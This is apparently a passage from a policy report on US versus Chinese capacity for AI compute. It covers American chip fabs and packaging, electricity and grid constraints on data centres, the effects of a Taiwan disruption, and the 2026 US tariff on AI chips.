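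Samsung and Micron add little to the supply of AI accelerators made in the United States. Samsung signed a contract in July 2025 to make Tesla's AI6 chips, which are mainly for cars and robots, at its new plant in Taylor, Texas. Micron makes ordinary memory in Virginia and is building a larger plant in Idaho. No company makes or packages HBM in the United States.

Most of the planned capacity is still under construction or exists only as an announcement.

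| Plant | Product | Status in late 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 4-nanometre logic | operating | since late 2024 |
| Intel Fab 52, Arizona | 18A logic | operating, yields still rising | since late 2025 |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 3-nanometre logic | built, equipment going in | second half of 2027 |
| Amkor, Arizona | advanced packaging | under construction | early 2028 |
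| SK hynix, Indiana | HBM packaging | under construction | second half of 2028 |
| TSMC Arizona, packaging | CoWoS | under construction | before 2029 |
| TSMC Arizona, third fab | 2- and 1.6-nanometre logic | under construction | by 2030 |
| TSMC Arizona, fifth fab | not announced | ground broken on 4 December | no date |

TSMC has pledged a total of $265 billion for Arizona. President Trump said $365 billion at the ceremony for the fifth fab, but TSMC told Reuters that its plans had not grown, as GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports. The most recent $100 billion, pledged in July 2026, is for at least four more fabs and additional packaging plants. TSMC gave no timeline and said the pace would depend on demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*.

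The January 2026 trade agreement with Taiwan is also smaller than it sounds. The Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) describes $250 billion of direct investment and another $250 billion of "additional Taiwan investment". The second sum is credit that Taiwan's government will provide to the companies, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*, so some of it may finance the same projects as the first.

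### How much American demand these plants can meet

American plants will meet practically none of the demand for finished AI accelerators in 2026, because the chips still need packaging in Taiwan.

Their share of logic dies is larger, and a rough calculation gives a range. The first Arizona fab makes 20,000 wafers a month, or 240,000 a year. A wafer has room for about 65 dies as large as Blackwell's, and if four fifths of them are usable, each wafer provides enough for 26 chips. Each Blackwell chip equals about 2.5 H100e, so one wafer provides about 65 H100e. If American buyers take 78 percent of the world's estimated additions in 2026, as they did in the first half of the year, they will add about 23 million H100e.

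| Share of Arizona wafers used for Blackwell | Compute | Share of US additions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 million H100e | 7% |
| 25% | 3.9 million H100e | 17% |
| 50% | 7.8 million H100e | 34% |

The lower end is more likely because Apple is a large customer. Apple says the fab will make over 100 million chips for it in 2026. At about 500 phone-sized chips per wafer, Apple would need 200,000 wafers, leaving 40,000 for everyone else, enough for 11 percent of American additions. That share could be higher because some of Apple's chips are smaller and the fab may be producing more than TSMC planned.

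TSMC plans to make about 30 percent of its 2-nanometre and more advanced chips in Arizona eventually, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*. An older estimate in TweakTown's *TSMC plans to boost investment in Arizona* puts Arizona's share at 18 percent, or 30,000 of 170,000 2-nanometre wafers a month. If Arizona's share of AI logic were the same, and the United States still took 78 percent of new compute, these plans would cover between 23 and 38 percent of American demand for logic dies. TSMC may not reach even the lower figure by 2030, since its third Arizona fab is due to start volume production around then. TrendForce reports that TSMC also plans 13 more advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan.

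Packaging will probably limit the supply of finished American chips more than logic manufacturing will. Google has reportedly booked Intel to package over 3 million TPUs in 2028. If they were all as powerful as today's TPUv7, they would provide as much computing power as about 7 million H100s, or 5 percent of the capacity the United States would add that year at the current growth rate. Newer TPUs should be more powerful, so the share could be two or three times as high if Intel does all the work in the United States. TSMC and Amkor haven't said how many AI chips their Arizona plants will package. A reasonable guess is that American plants will package 10 to 20 percent of the AI compute the country needs in 2030.

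Most of those chips would still contain foreign memory. SK hynix's Indiana plant will stack and package HBM, but the company makes its memory dies in South Korea. Zuhair, in *President Trump's "Made in USA" Narrative Might Have Failed For the iPhone*, reports a more optimistic forecast that the United States could meet up to half of its chip demand by 2032, but it covers all chips and is a poor guide to AI accelerators.

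### Why new fabs take years

A chip fab typically takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). CNAS gives two to four years, sometimes longer. The builders first complete a clean room, because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. Engineers then install the machines and adjust hundreds of production steps until enough of the chips work. Finally, each customer has to test its own designs on the new line.

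TSMC finished the building for its second Arizona fab in 2025 but will need about two more years to reach volume production. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that equipment was due to start arriving in the fourth quarter of 2026 and that the third fab should reach the same stage in September 2027. TSMC is trying to cut construction time in the United States to two years, according to TrendForce.

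Manufacturers also hesitate to invest early. A fab costs billions of dollars and can open just as demand falls, as happened after the shortages of the COVID-19 pandemic. TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though the AI boom had begun. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, has said he is "very nervous" about whether demand for AI will last. That caution partly caused the 2026 shortage. TSMC's customers had booked all the capacity of its fourth Arizona fab before construction began.

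### Why American production costs more

Higher American wages explain little of the extra cost. Labour makes up less than 2 percent of the cost of an advanced wafer, according to Silicon Wire's *TSMC Arizona Turns Profitable*. If wages were 2 percent of the cost in Taiwan and three times as high in Arizona, the wafer would cost only 4 percent more. The article attributes most of the premium to equipment, construction and a chemical supply chain that is still immature in the United States. Silicon Wire is a little-known site and gives no percentages for those three items, so this breakdown is only a rough guide. Scale matters too, because TSMC can spread the cost of suppliers and engineering teams over many more plants in Taiwan than in Arizona, where it has only a few fabs.

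Analysts expected TSMC to raise prices at its American fabs by more than 10 percent in 2026. Logic accounts for less than a third of an AI chip's component costs, so a 10 percent rise in wafer prices would increase those costs by less than 3 percent. Nvidia and its competitors can easily afford this, given their profit on each chip. The long wait for new plants is a bigger obstacle than the higher prices.

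Congress tried to reduce the cost difference with the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which offers grants and a tax credit. The Commerce Department awarded up to $7.9 billion in grants to Intel, $6.6 billion to TSMC, about $6.2 billion to Micron and $4.7 billion to Samsung. It also promised up to $458 million for SK hynix's plant in Indiana and about $400 million for Amkor's plant in Arizona. In August 2025 the government converted Intel's unpaid grants into a stake of about 10 percent in the company.

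The tax credit is worth more to a company that builds several fabs. It has covered 35 percent of eligible investment since Congress raised the rate in 2025, so a company that spends $20 billion gets back $7 billion, more than TSMC's entire grant. But the credit only covers fabs whose construction begins by 31 December 2026. TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab less than four weeks before this deadline. Unless Congress extends the credit, fabs that TSMC starts later will cost it considerably more, although companies that build in the United States may get relief from tariffs.

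### If production in Taiwan stopped

Bloomberg Economics has modelled the effects of a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan. It estimates that losing Taiwan's factories would cut the world's supply of cutting-edge logic chips by 62 percent. In a war between the United States and China, disruption to shipping, materials and packaging would worsen the shortage, and production of advanced electronics outside China would fall by 75 percent. American GDP would be 6.6 percent lower after a year.

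The model assumes that each industry's output falls in line with its supply of chips and that a war lasts a year. It uses factory capacity from 2024, before TSMC's Arizona fab added much. Bloomberg Economics didn't estimate the effect on AI compute, but its percentages can be applied to the growth projection for 2026 and 2027. In that projection, the United States has about 36 million H100e at the end of 2026 and adds another 57 million in 2027 if chip supply isn't disrupted.

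| Disruption throughout 2027 | New US compute | US total at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57 million H100e | 93 million H100e |
| 62% loss of supply | 22 million H100e | 58 million H100e |
| 75% loss of supply | 14 million H100e | 51 million H100e |
| No new AI chips | 0 | 36 million H100e |

The last row is probably closest to what would happen after companies used up their inventories. Bloomberg's 62 percent figure treats all advanced logic chips alike, so it counts plants that couldn't quickly make or package Nvidia's designs. The Arizona fab could keep producing Blackwell dies, but TSMC would have nowhere to package them. Inventories would help for a while, since chips often take a quarter or two to go from sale to operation. Chips already in American data centres would keep running, so the United States would lose growth in computing capacity rather than existing capacity.

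In *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, Martin, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) used a tabletop exercise for RAND, a research organisation, to test the US government's options if China took control of Taiwan, peacefully or by force. Participants from Congress, the executive branch and industries that use chips found no good short-term response in either case, and most had not known how long it would take to replace Taiwan's production. US production of logic chips has grown since 2023, but the country still can't package the chips its AI companies need.

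Estimates of the recovery time vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online forum post, cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that global production of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for about 15 years. Amkor's project gives a more concrete minimum for packaging. It broke ground in October 2025 and expects to start production in early 2028, more than two years later, even with normal access to Asian equipment and materials. A war could also close ports in South Korea and Japan, so American plants might be short of memory even after they could package their own chips.

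## Electricity supply and the equipment that delivers it

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and can power far more AI chips than it has. American companies have far more chips but often wait years for a site with enough electricity to run them. The main American problem is delivering electricity, because connecting a large new site to the grid takes longer than building the data centre.

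### Generation and new capacity

China used about 10,400 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to its National Energy Administration. American power plants generated about 4,400, according to the US Energy Information Administration. One gigawatt of capacity running at full output all year produces 8.76 terawatt-hours. In 2024, coal supplied 58 percent of China's electricity and gas supplied 43 percent of America's, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2025*.

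China also adds more electricity demand each year than the United States. Its demand grew 5.2 percent in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) mid-2026 update, *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. American demand grew 2.1 percent, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*. Those increases were roughly 500 terawatt-hours in China and 90 in the United States. China's increase was about as large as the 485 terawatt-hours that all the world's data centres used in 2025, a total given in the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

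At the end of October 2026, China had 4,160 gigawatts of generating capacity, up 10.9 percent from a year earlier, including 1,330 of solar and 710 of wind, according to 每日经济新闻's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026). The United States has roughly 1,300 gigawatts. In the table, China's latest additions are calculated from those growth rates. The American column shows the capacity that developers told the EIA early in 2026 they planned to finish that year.

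| Capacity added | China, 2025 | China, year to October 2026 | United States, planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315 GW | 186 GW | 43 GW |
| Wind | 119 GW | 118 GW | 12 GW |
| Coal, gas, nuclear and hydro | 106 GW | 104 GW | 6 GW, nearly all gas |
| **Total without batteries** | **540 GW** | **409 GW** | **about 62 GW** |

The two Chinese columns overlap by two months. Chinese solar construction slowed because developers had rushed to finish projects before June 2025, when the government stopped guaranteeing prices for new plants. For 2026, American developers also planned 24 gigawatts of batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it. In 2025 they added 53 gigawatts in total, including 27 of solar and 15 of batteries.

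### Why a gigawatt of solar yields less energy

A plant's capacity is the most power it can produce at one moment. The energy it produces in a year also depends on its capacity factor, its average output as a share of that maximum:

**Energy in a year = capacity × 8,760 hours × capacity factor**

Solar panels produce nothing at night and little under cloud, while a nuclear plant runs almost all the time. The capacity factors below are approximate recent averages.

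| One gigawatt of | Capacity factor | Energy in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Solar in China | 14% | 1.2 TWh |
| Solar in the United States | 24% | 2.1 TWh |
| Wind in the United States | 34% | 3.0 TWh |
| Efficient gas plants in the United States | 60% | 5.3 TWh |
| Nuclear in the United States | 92% | 8.1 TWh |

Gas plants could run more than 60 percent of the time, but their owners reduce output when other power is cheaper. Solar panels produce a smaller share of their maximum output than nuclear plants do, so the 186 gigawatts of solar that China added in the year to October 2026 will produce about as much energy as 28 gigawatts of nuclear plants, which is still a very large addition for one year.

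An AI data centre draws power day and night. Supplying a steady gigawatt from American solar alone would take more than 4 gigawatts of panels, plus enough batteries to last through the night and a run of cloudy days. Most large sites therefore rely on the grid or on gas. China can back up its solar and wind with coal plants when the weather is poor.

### How much capacity is spare

Chinese power plants ran for an average of 2,406 hours, or 33 percent of the time, in the first ten months of 2026. That was 214 hours fewer than a year earlier. The average includes solar and wind, which can't raise their output on demand, so it overstates how much more electricity the system could produce when needed.

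China could generate more electricity from the coal plants it already has. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* reports that most of the coal plants China has added in recent years run well under half the time. China has about 1,200 gigawatts of coal capacity. If all of it ran 5 percentage points more of the time, it would produce another 60 gigawatts on average, or about 525 terawatt-hours a year. That is more electricity than all the world's data centres combined used in 2025. The extra output would require more coal and raise emissions, and it would not be available everywhere on the hottest summer evenings, when the plants are already heavily used.

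China's surplus seems to be growing. In mid-2026 the IEA forecast that Chinese demand would rise 5.5 percent this year, but official statistics show that generation by large producers rose only 1.8 percent from January to October, according to a headline on the page of 第一财经's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026). The official series leaves out much rooftop solar, which explains part of the difference, but capacity is still growing much faster than output. Grid operators also have to reject some wind and solar power because the lines are full or demand is low. They rejected more than 5 percent of each in 2025, according to preliminary figures summarised by the energy association AEA, up from 4.1 percent of wind and 3.2 percent of solar in 2024.

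The United States has much less spare electricity where companies want to build. PJM runs the grid in 13 eastern states, including Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. PJM holds auctions to set what it pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. The price rose from $29 per megawatt-day for the year beginning in June 2024 to $333 for the year beginning in June 2027. The higher price was the most PJM's rules allowed, and the auction still fell more than 6 gigawatts short of PJM's target for reliable supply.

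### Demand from data centres

The United States has more data centres to power than China and a smaller grid. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) attributed 45 percent of the world's 415 terawatt-hours of data centre electricity use in 2024 to the United States and 25 percent to China, or about 187 and 104 terawatt-hours. These figures include ordinary data centres as well as AI sites. Data centres used more than 4 percent of American electricity and about 1 percent of China's.

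Data centres accounted for about half of the growth in American electricity demand in 2025, according to Energy Connects' *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says*. *Energy and AI* projected that their annual electricity use would rise by 240 terawatt-hours in the United States and 175 terawatt-hours in China by 2030. China's total demand grew by 175 terawatt-hours in about four months of 2025. Adjusting is harder for American utilities, which had planned for flat demand for 15 years.

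The IEA's estimate of global data-centre electricity use in 2030 has changed little. Its World Energy Outlook of November 2026 projects about 1,000 terawatt-hours under governments' current policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). An earlier IEA projection this year was 950 terawatt-hours. Much of the growth will be concentrated at a few sites. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that the outlook counts 93 large AI sites with a combined planned capacity of around 50 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of Great Britain.

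### Prices, subsidies and where China builds

China steers data centres towards regions with cheap electricity. The national "East Data, West Compute" programme, launched in 2022, designates eight hubs for them. Four are in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, which have plenty of land and power but are far from the big coastal cities. The distance adds a short delay to each response, which matters little for training and is tolerable for many other uses. Huawei's Horinger site is in the Inner Mongolian hub.

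Local governments also subsidise data centres' electricity. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. The cuts brought the price to about 0.4 yuan, or 5.6 US cents, per kilowatt-hour, compared with an average of about 9 cents for American industry. Data centres with Nvidia chips did not qualify, so the subsidy compensates companies for the extra electricity that Chinese chips use.

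The Horinger site shows that the price of electricity matters little. Epoch AI estimates that the operating part of the site cost $6.4 billion to build. If it drew 240 megawatts around the clock, including cooling, its electricity would cost about $120 million a year at the subsidised Chinese price and $190 million at the American one. The annual difference is about 1 percent of the building cost. Cheap power makes Chinese AI slightly cheaper to run, but a company that can get chips and a grid connection will readily pay the American price.

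The hubs have also attracted too much construction. Senior officials, including President Xi Jinping, have warned against overinvestment in data centres, and developers have cancelled many projects. A data centre in a remote province may have a good electricity supply but lack chips or customers.

### Why American sites wait for power

A developer starts by asking the local utility or grid operator for a connection. Engineers then simulate the grid with the new site attached, including what happens if a line or power plant fails. If the site would overload anything, they work out which lines and substations need upgrades and who should pay. New power plants go through a similar study, so a shortage of generation can't be fixed quickly either.

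Speculative applications lengthen the wait for a grid connection, which can reach five to ten years in many places. Developers often apply in several places for one data centre and build wherever is ready soonest. When one project drops out, engineers may have to redo the studies for the projects behind it in the queue. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, had requests from large users for 63 gigawatts in December 2024 and over 230 gigawatts in January 2026, compared with a record peak demand of 85 gigawatts. Most of those projects will never be built, but ERCOT can't easily tell which ones will.

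Transmission lines take even longer to build, usually four to eight years for a new high-voltage line in advanced economies. An American line may need approval from several states and hundreds of landowners, and a state that gets neither power nor jobs from the line has little reason to agree. State-owned companies own almost all of China's grid and build it to a national plan, which is why it can carry power thousands of kilometres from western deserts to coastal cities.

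Local opposition can stop a data centre project even after it has a grid connection. Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, counted 20 American projects worth $98 billion that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and sided against the industry in nearly all, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

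Developers can move to another county, so the votes don't measure how many gigawatts the country will lose. But developers who move must apply for a new connection, and few towns have spare grid capacity. If opposition spreads to those towns, developers may have to build farther from existing lines.

Finally, the utility or developer needs equipment. Large transformers, which change the voltage between transmission lines and a site, take two to three years to arrive, and a missing one can hold up a finished building. A gas turbine takes around five years, so one ordered today may not arrive until late 2031. Companies try to do all this in parallel, and a developer can save years by reserving equipment early.

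### Ways around the grid

American developers increasingly plan to generate their own power. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas plants may supply data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Satellite images show that only about a fifth of the American projects had started clearing land or building.

The IEA calculates that a reliable on-site gas plant needs 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the data centre's load. On-site plants need the spare capacity because there is no grid to supply power when a turbine fails or needs maintenance. The power that AI servers draw can also swing by more than half their rated capacity within a second, because thousands of chips start and stop calculating together. Developers add batteries to absorb the fastest swings.

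If the IEA's figure of 15 to 27 gigawatts includes all the installed generators, those generators could meet 9 to 21 gigawatts of demand. After cooling and electrical losses, that leaves roughly 6 to 15 gigawatts for computers. Even 15 gigawatts would not run all the chips Nvidia will make in 2026. On-site gas can't replace the grid, though it can get particular data centres running sooner.

Generating power on site with gas turbines may not be faster than waiting for a grid connection. Turbine orders rose 70 percent in 2025, and data centres compete for turbines with utilities in many countries. Some developers use piston engines, fuel cells or smaller turbines based on jet engines, which are easier to get but usually produce more expensive power.

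Flexible connections, which let a utility connect a data centre before finishing every upgrade, could help more. The data centre accepts that the utility may cut its supply for a few hours when demand peaks, and it then runs on batteries or does less computing. Norris and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Rethinking Load Growth* that American grids could take 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25 percent of their electricity each year. The estimate covers generation but not whether local lines could carry the power. According to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, flexible connections and better use of existing lines could allow up to 1,600 of the 2,500 gigawatts of projects in connection queues worldwide. Those projects include renewables and storage as well as data centres.

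Companies also look for sites that already have a grid connection, such as old factories and cryptocurrency mines, or buy power from existing nuclear plants. New reactors will come too late to matter this decade. Data centre companies had conditional agreements for 45 gigawatts of small reactors by early 2026, up from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, but almost none of those reactors has been built.

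### Who makes the equipment

China is strong in most power-system equipment. The main exception is large gas turbines, which matter most to American developers trying to avoid the grid.

| Equipment | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Large transformers | largest producer, often credited with about 60% of world capacity | imports about 80% of supply |
| Large gas turbines | builds them but relies partly on foreign designs | home of GE Vernova, one of three leading makers |
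| Batteries | over three quarters of world output | growing production, but dependent on Chinese cells and materials |
| Data centre cooling | many domestic suppliers | several leading suppliers, including Vertiv and Trane |

The trade press often repeats the 60 percent figure for transformers, usually without explaining how it was calculated, so it is only a rough guide. The American import share is a 2025 estimate from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. Mexico and South Korea are major suppliers, so this share does not mean that most American transformers come from China. American factories are expanding, but large transformers are built to order and need skilled workers to wind the coils, as well as a special grade of steel that only one American company makes. US tariffs on metals also raise the price of transformers.

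American dependence on China is greatest in batteries. According to the IEA, China makes over three quarters of all lithium-ion batteries, including those for cars. Its share is even higher for the iron-based type that most grid projects use. The IEA expects data centres worldwide to install 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030. A battery shortage would affect flexible connections and on-site gas plants, the two main ways American companies hope to get power sooner.

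GE Vernova, Germany's Siemens Energy and Japan's Mitsubishi Heavy Industries dominate the market for large gas turbines. All three were cautious about expanding after a collapse in orders in the late 2010s left them with idle factories. China needs these machines less because it can use coal. The manufacture of cooling equipment is less concentrated than that of batteries or turbines, and no reliable figure exists for China's share of the cooling equipment used in data centres. Japanese and Korean manufacturers are making more grid equipment, which should help American buyers, although Rhodium Group expects American supply to stay tight through 2030.

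### How much power the new chips need

The value of China's electricity surplus depends on how many chips China has to run. Horinger gets about 476 H100e from each megawatt of IT power, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 gets about 1,173. The table uses these rates to estimate the power needed to run the chips that Huawei and Nvidia are expected to produce in 2026, which total 880,000 H100e for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. The last column multiplies the IT power by 1.4 to account for cooling and electrical losses.

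| Output in 2026 | H100e per megawatt | IT power | Power for the whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, at Horinger's rate | 476 | 1.8 GW | 2.6 GW |
| Nvidia, at Horinger's rate | 476 | 48 GW | 68 GW |
| Nvidia, at Colossus 2's rate | 1,173 | 20 GW | 27 GW |

Huawei's 2026 output may need more power than Horinger's figures suggest, because Horinger's chips are mostly 910Cs, while most of Huawei's 2026 output is the newer Ascend 950. Epoch AI projects that Building 6 at Horinger, which should open with 950s in February 2028, will add 37,000 H100e and 135 megawatts of IT power, or only 274 H100e per megawatt. If all the 950s made in 2026 ran at that rate, Huawei's output would need about 2.7 gigawatts of IT power, or 3.8 gigawatts with cooling.

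China can easily supply the electricity needed to run the chips Huawei makes in a year. Its wind and solar plants generated about 2,300 terawatt-hours in 2025, so the 5 percent that grid operators turned away would have averaged about 14 gigawatts. That power wasn't always available at the right time or place, but it was several times what those chips would use.

Surplus power does help China in one way, by letting it run inefficient chips. If Huawei's chips were as efficient as Colossus 2's, its 2026 output would need about 0.75 gigawatts of IT power. Even at the higher estimate of 2.7 gigawatts, the inefficiency adds only about 2 gigawatts, in a country that added 409 gigawatts of generating capacity in a year. Needing that much extra power would be crippling for a company as short of it as some American developers are. Chinese designs can also be efficient. The specifications collected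 by Blablová and Rahman show that the BR100, from the Chinese company Biren, does about twice as many 16-bit operations per joule as Huawei's Ascend 910B and a third more than the H100. Export controls cut Biren off from TSMC's wafers before it could make the chip in volume.

Extra electricity is a poor substitute for more chips, however. An operator can run a chip faster by giving it more power, but higher speeds need a higher voltage, so power use rises roughly with the cube of the speed. Doubling the power would make a chip only about 26 percent faster, even if the cooling system could remove the extra heat.

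Rhodium Group estimates that by 2030 China will have enough electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centres using American hardware, more than double the projected American capacity. Because Huawei's CloudMatrix uses 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's GB200 system for the same computing, Rhodium lowers this figure to the equivalent of about 110 gigawatts. It concludes that China will have ample power to match total American compute.

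Using those 110 gigawatts would take chips equivalent to 90 million to 130 million H100s at Colossus 2's efficiency, depending on whether the 110 gigawatts includes cooling. China will probably have about 3.3 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026. Even in Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei would produce only 12 to 18 million a year in 2030. Rhodium Group recognises that chips are the obstacle, so its 280-gigawatt figure is best read as evidence that power won't limit China this decade.

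### Will power slow the United States before 2030?

Some companies have already run short of power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company could end up with chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in. Rhodium Group calls energy and transmission the core constraints on AI data centres outside China. Planned projects in Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what their grids can support, according to the IEA's November outlook, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

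Epoch AI took the opposite view in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025). Power is about a tenth of the cost of running an AI data centre, so companies can pay double for it and still make money. That gives them reason to buy expensive gas engines, solar panels with batteries or whatever else is available. Queues also exaggerate the shortage because they contain many duplicate requests.

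Horinger's electricity bill supports Epoch AI's view that cost is the weaker part of the concern about electricity. But buyers who are willing to pay still have to wait for turbines and transformers. How much power is needed depends heavily on how fast chip supply grows. The next table assumes that world chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, that the United States takes 78 percent of new compute, and that chip efficiency starts at Colossus 2's level and improves 40 percent a year.

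| Year | New US compute | IT power | Power for the whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 23 million H100e | 20 GW | 27 GW |
| 2027 | 57 million H100e | 35 GW | 49 GW |
| 2028 | 143 million H100e | 62 GW | 87 GW |

The total for the three years is more than 160 gigawatts, about a fifth of the record peak demand on the whole American grid. On the optimistic estimates above, flexible connections and on-site gas could together supply about 100 gigawatts. At that rate of growth, power supply would almost certainly constrain the United States by 2028.

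Chip supply may slow before then. Analysts estimate that high-bandwidth memory production can support at most about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year worldwide through 2027, and the chips sold in 2026 already need about that much. If memory supply limits new IT power to 25 gigawatts in 2027, the American share would need about 27 gigawatts for whole sites instead of 49. Meeting that need would be hard, but easier, especially as some of that capacity could go into American-owned data centres abroad.

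Limited access to power is therefore likely to delay individual American sites through 2027 and to influence where companies build. A nationwide slowdown becomes more likely in 2028 and 2029, when new memory factories should let chip production grow faster but few of the turbines and transmission lines ordered in 2026 will be in place. Grid connection reforms and flexible data centres are most likely to prevent this, because they use existing power plants and lines.

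## United States tariffs on chips and their inputs

The US tariff on AI chips covers only a small part of US imports of AI hardware. It adds 25 percent to the cost of products containing chips like Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, but does not apply to Nvidia's newer Blackwell systems. It also exempts almost every use inside the United States, so the importers who pay it are mainly those sending chips on to China. President Trump has repeatedly threatened a much wider chip tariff, but he had not ordered one by 6 December 2026.

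### The January 2026 proclamation

Trump imposed the tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. The law requires the Commerce Department to investigate, but not to show that another country broke trade rules or that the imports hurt American companies. The department opened its chip investigation in April 2025 and sent Trump its report on 22 December. It has not published the report, but the White House proclamation of 14 January, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), gives its main finding, which is that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it needs.

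The tariff applies to a product that meets two conditions. It must fall under customs heading 8471.50, 8471.80 or 8473.30, which cover servers, other computer units and computer parts. Federal Reserve staff use the same three kinds of goods to track imports of AI hardware. The product must also be or contain a logic chip within one of two performance bands. Each band sets limits on memory bandwidth and total processing performance, a score the Commerce Department also uses in its export licensing policy.

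| | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Covered by the tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First band** | **14,000 to 17,500** | **4,500 to 5,000** | |
| Nvidia H200 | about 16,000 | 4,800 | yes |
| Nvidia H100 | about 16,000 | 3,350 | no |
| **Second band** | **20,800 to 21,100** | **5,800 to 6,200** | |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | yes |
| Nvidia B300 | about 54,000 | 8,000 | no |

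The tariff does not cover the H100, because its memory is too slow, or the B300, which is too powerful. The bands closely fit the H200 and MI325X, and the accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips*, names both chips as examples.

The 25 percent tariff applies to the value of the whole imported product. The importer of a server with eight H200s therefore pays duty on its processors, memory, power supplies and case as well as the H200s.

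### The data centre exemption

Even an H200 is exempt from the tariff if the importer declares that it is for one of seven uses in the United States: data centres, repairs and replacements, research and development, startups, consumer electronics, civil industry (such as factory robots) or the public sector. The Secretary of Commerce can add other uses that would strengthen the American technology supply chain, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* explains.

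The exemption for US data centres is narrow because the proclamation's annex defines them as facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work. An H200 draws about 700 watts, or 1.7 kilowatts with its share of the server, network and cooling, so 100 megawatts is enough for nearly 60,000 of them. Read literally, the definition excludes a company that puts a few thousand H200s in a smaller building. The company could still use the research exemption, or the startup exemption if it qualifies as an "emerging growth company", a securities law category for companies with annual revenue below about $1.2 billion.

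Importers must also be able to prove the use they claim. *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026), by the law firm White & Case, reports that the first customs instructions did not explain how. For other goods whose duty depends on their use, the customs service requires documents showing what the importer did with them.

Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, credits the data centre exemption with letting $143.2 billion of computer processing units enter the country almost free of the chip tariff in the first half of 2026. The performance bands probably matter more. A Blackwell server falls outside both bands, so it owes no chip tariff whatever its use. Hopper chips such as the H200 were only about a fifth of Nvidia's 2025 sales, and that share is shrinking. If Trump ended only the data centre exemption, most new American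 AI servers would still enter free of the chip tariff. He would have to widen or drop the bands to tax them.

### Chips that pass through the United States to China

The tariff makes more sense as part of the policy on selling H200s to China. Trump had said the United States would receive 25 percent of those sales. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows duties on imports. The licensing policy gives exporters a reason to bring the chips into the United States before sending them to China.

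To get an export licence for China, the exporter must have the product tested by an independent laboratory in the United States. Chips arriving from Taiwan for this testing fall within the first performance band, and none of the seven exemptions applies because the final user is in China. The importer pays the 25 percent tariff, and the chips can then be exported under the licence.

Importers can normally reclaim nearly all the duty on goods they later export, through a refund called drawback. The proclamation rules this out, so the government keeps the duty when the chips are exported to China. The National Law Review advises companies to plan for both the duty and the licence, because paying the duty doesn't guarantee a licence.

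If all $2.4 billion of the Hopper products that Nvidia sold in China in the quarter to 25 October passed through the United States, and customs valued them at the sale price, the 25 percent duty came to about $600 million. It may have been less, because the licensing policy requires tests only on samples from each shipment, and chips that go directly from Taiwan to Hong Kong owe no American import duty. The government can collect the duty on a whole shipment only if its licences require all of it to pass through the United States.

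The bands also tie the tariff to current export policy. If the US government allowed exports of a Blackwell chip to China, the chip would be too powerful for either band, and Trump would have to amend the proclamation to collect the 25 percent tariff on it.

### The second phase

The January tariff was the first part of a two-phase plan. For the second phase, to follow trade negotiations, the Commerce Department recommended broader chip tariffs at a "significant" rate, with lower duties for companies that invest in American chip production. The proclamation says only that Trump "may consider" this, depending on how the negotiations go.

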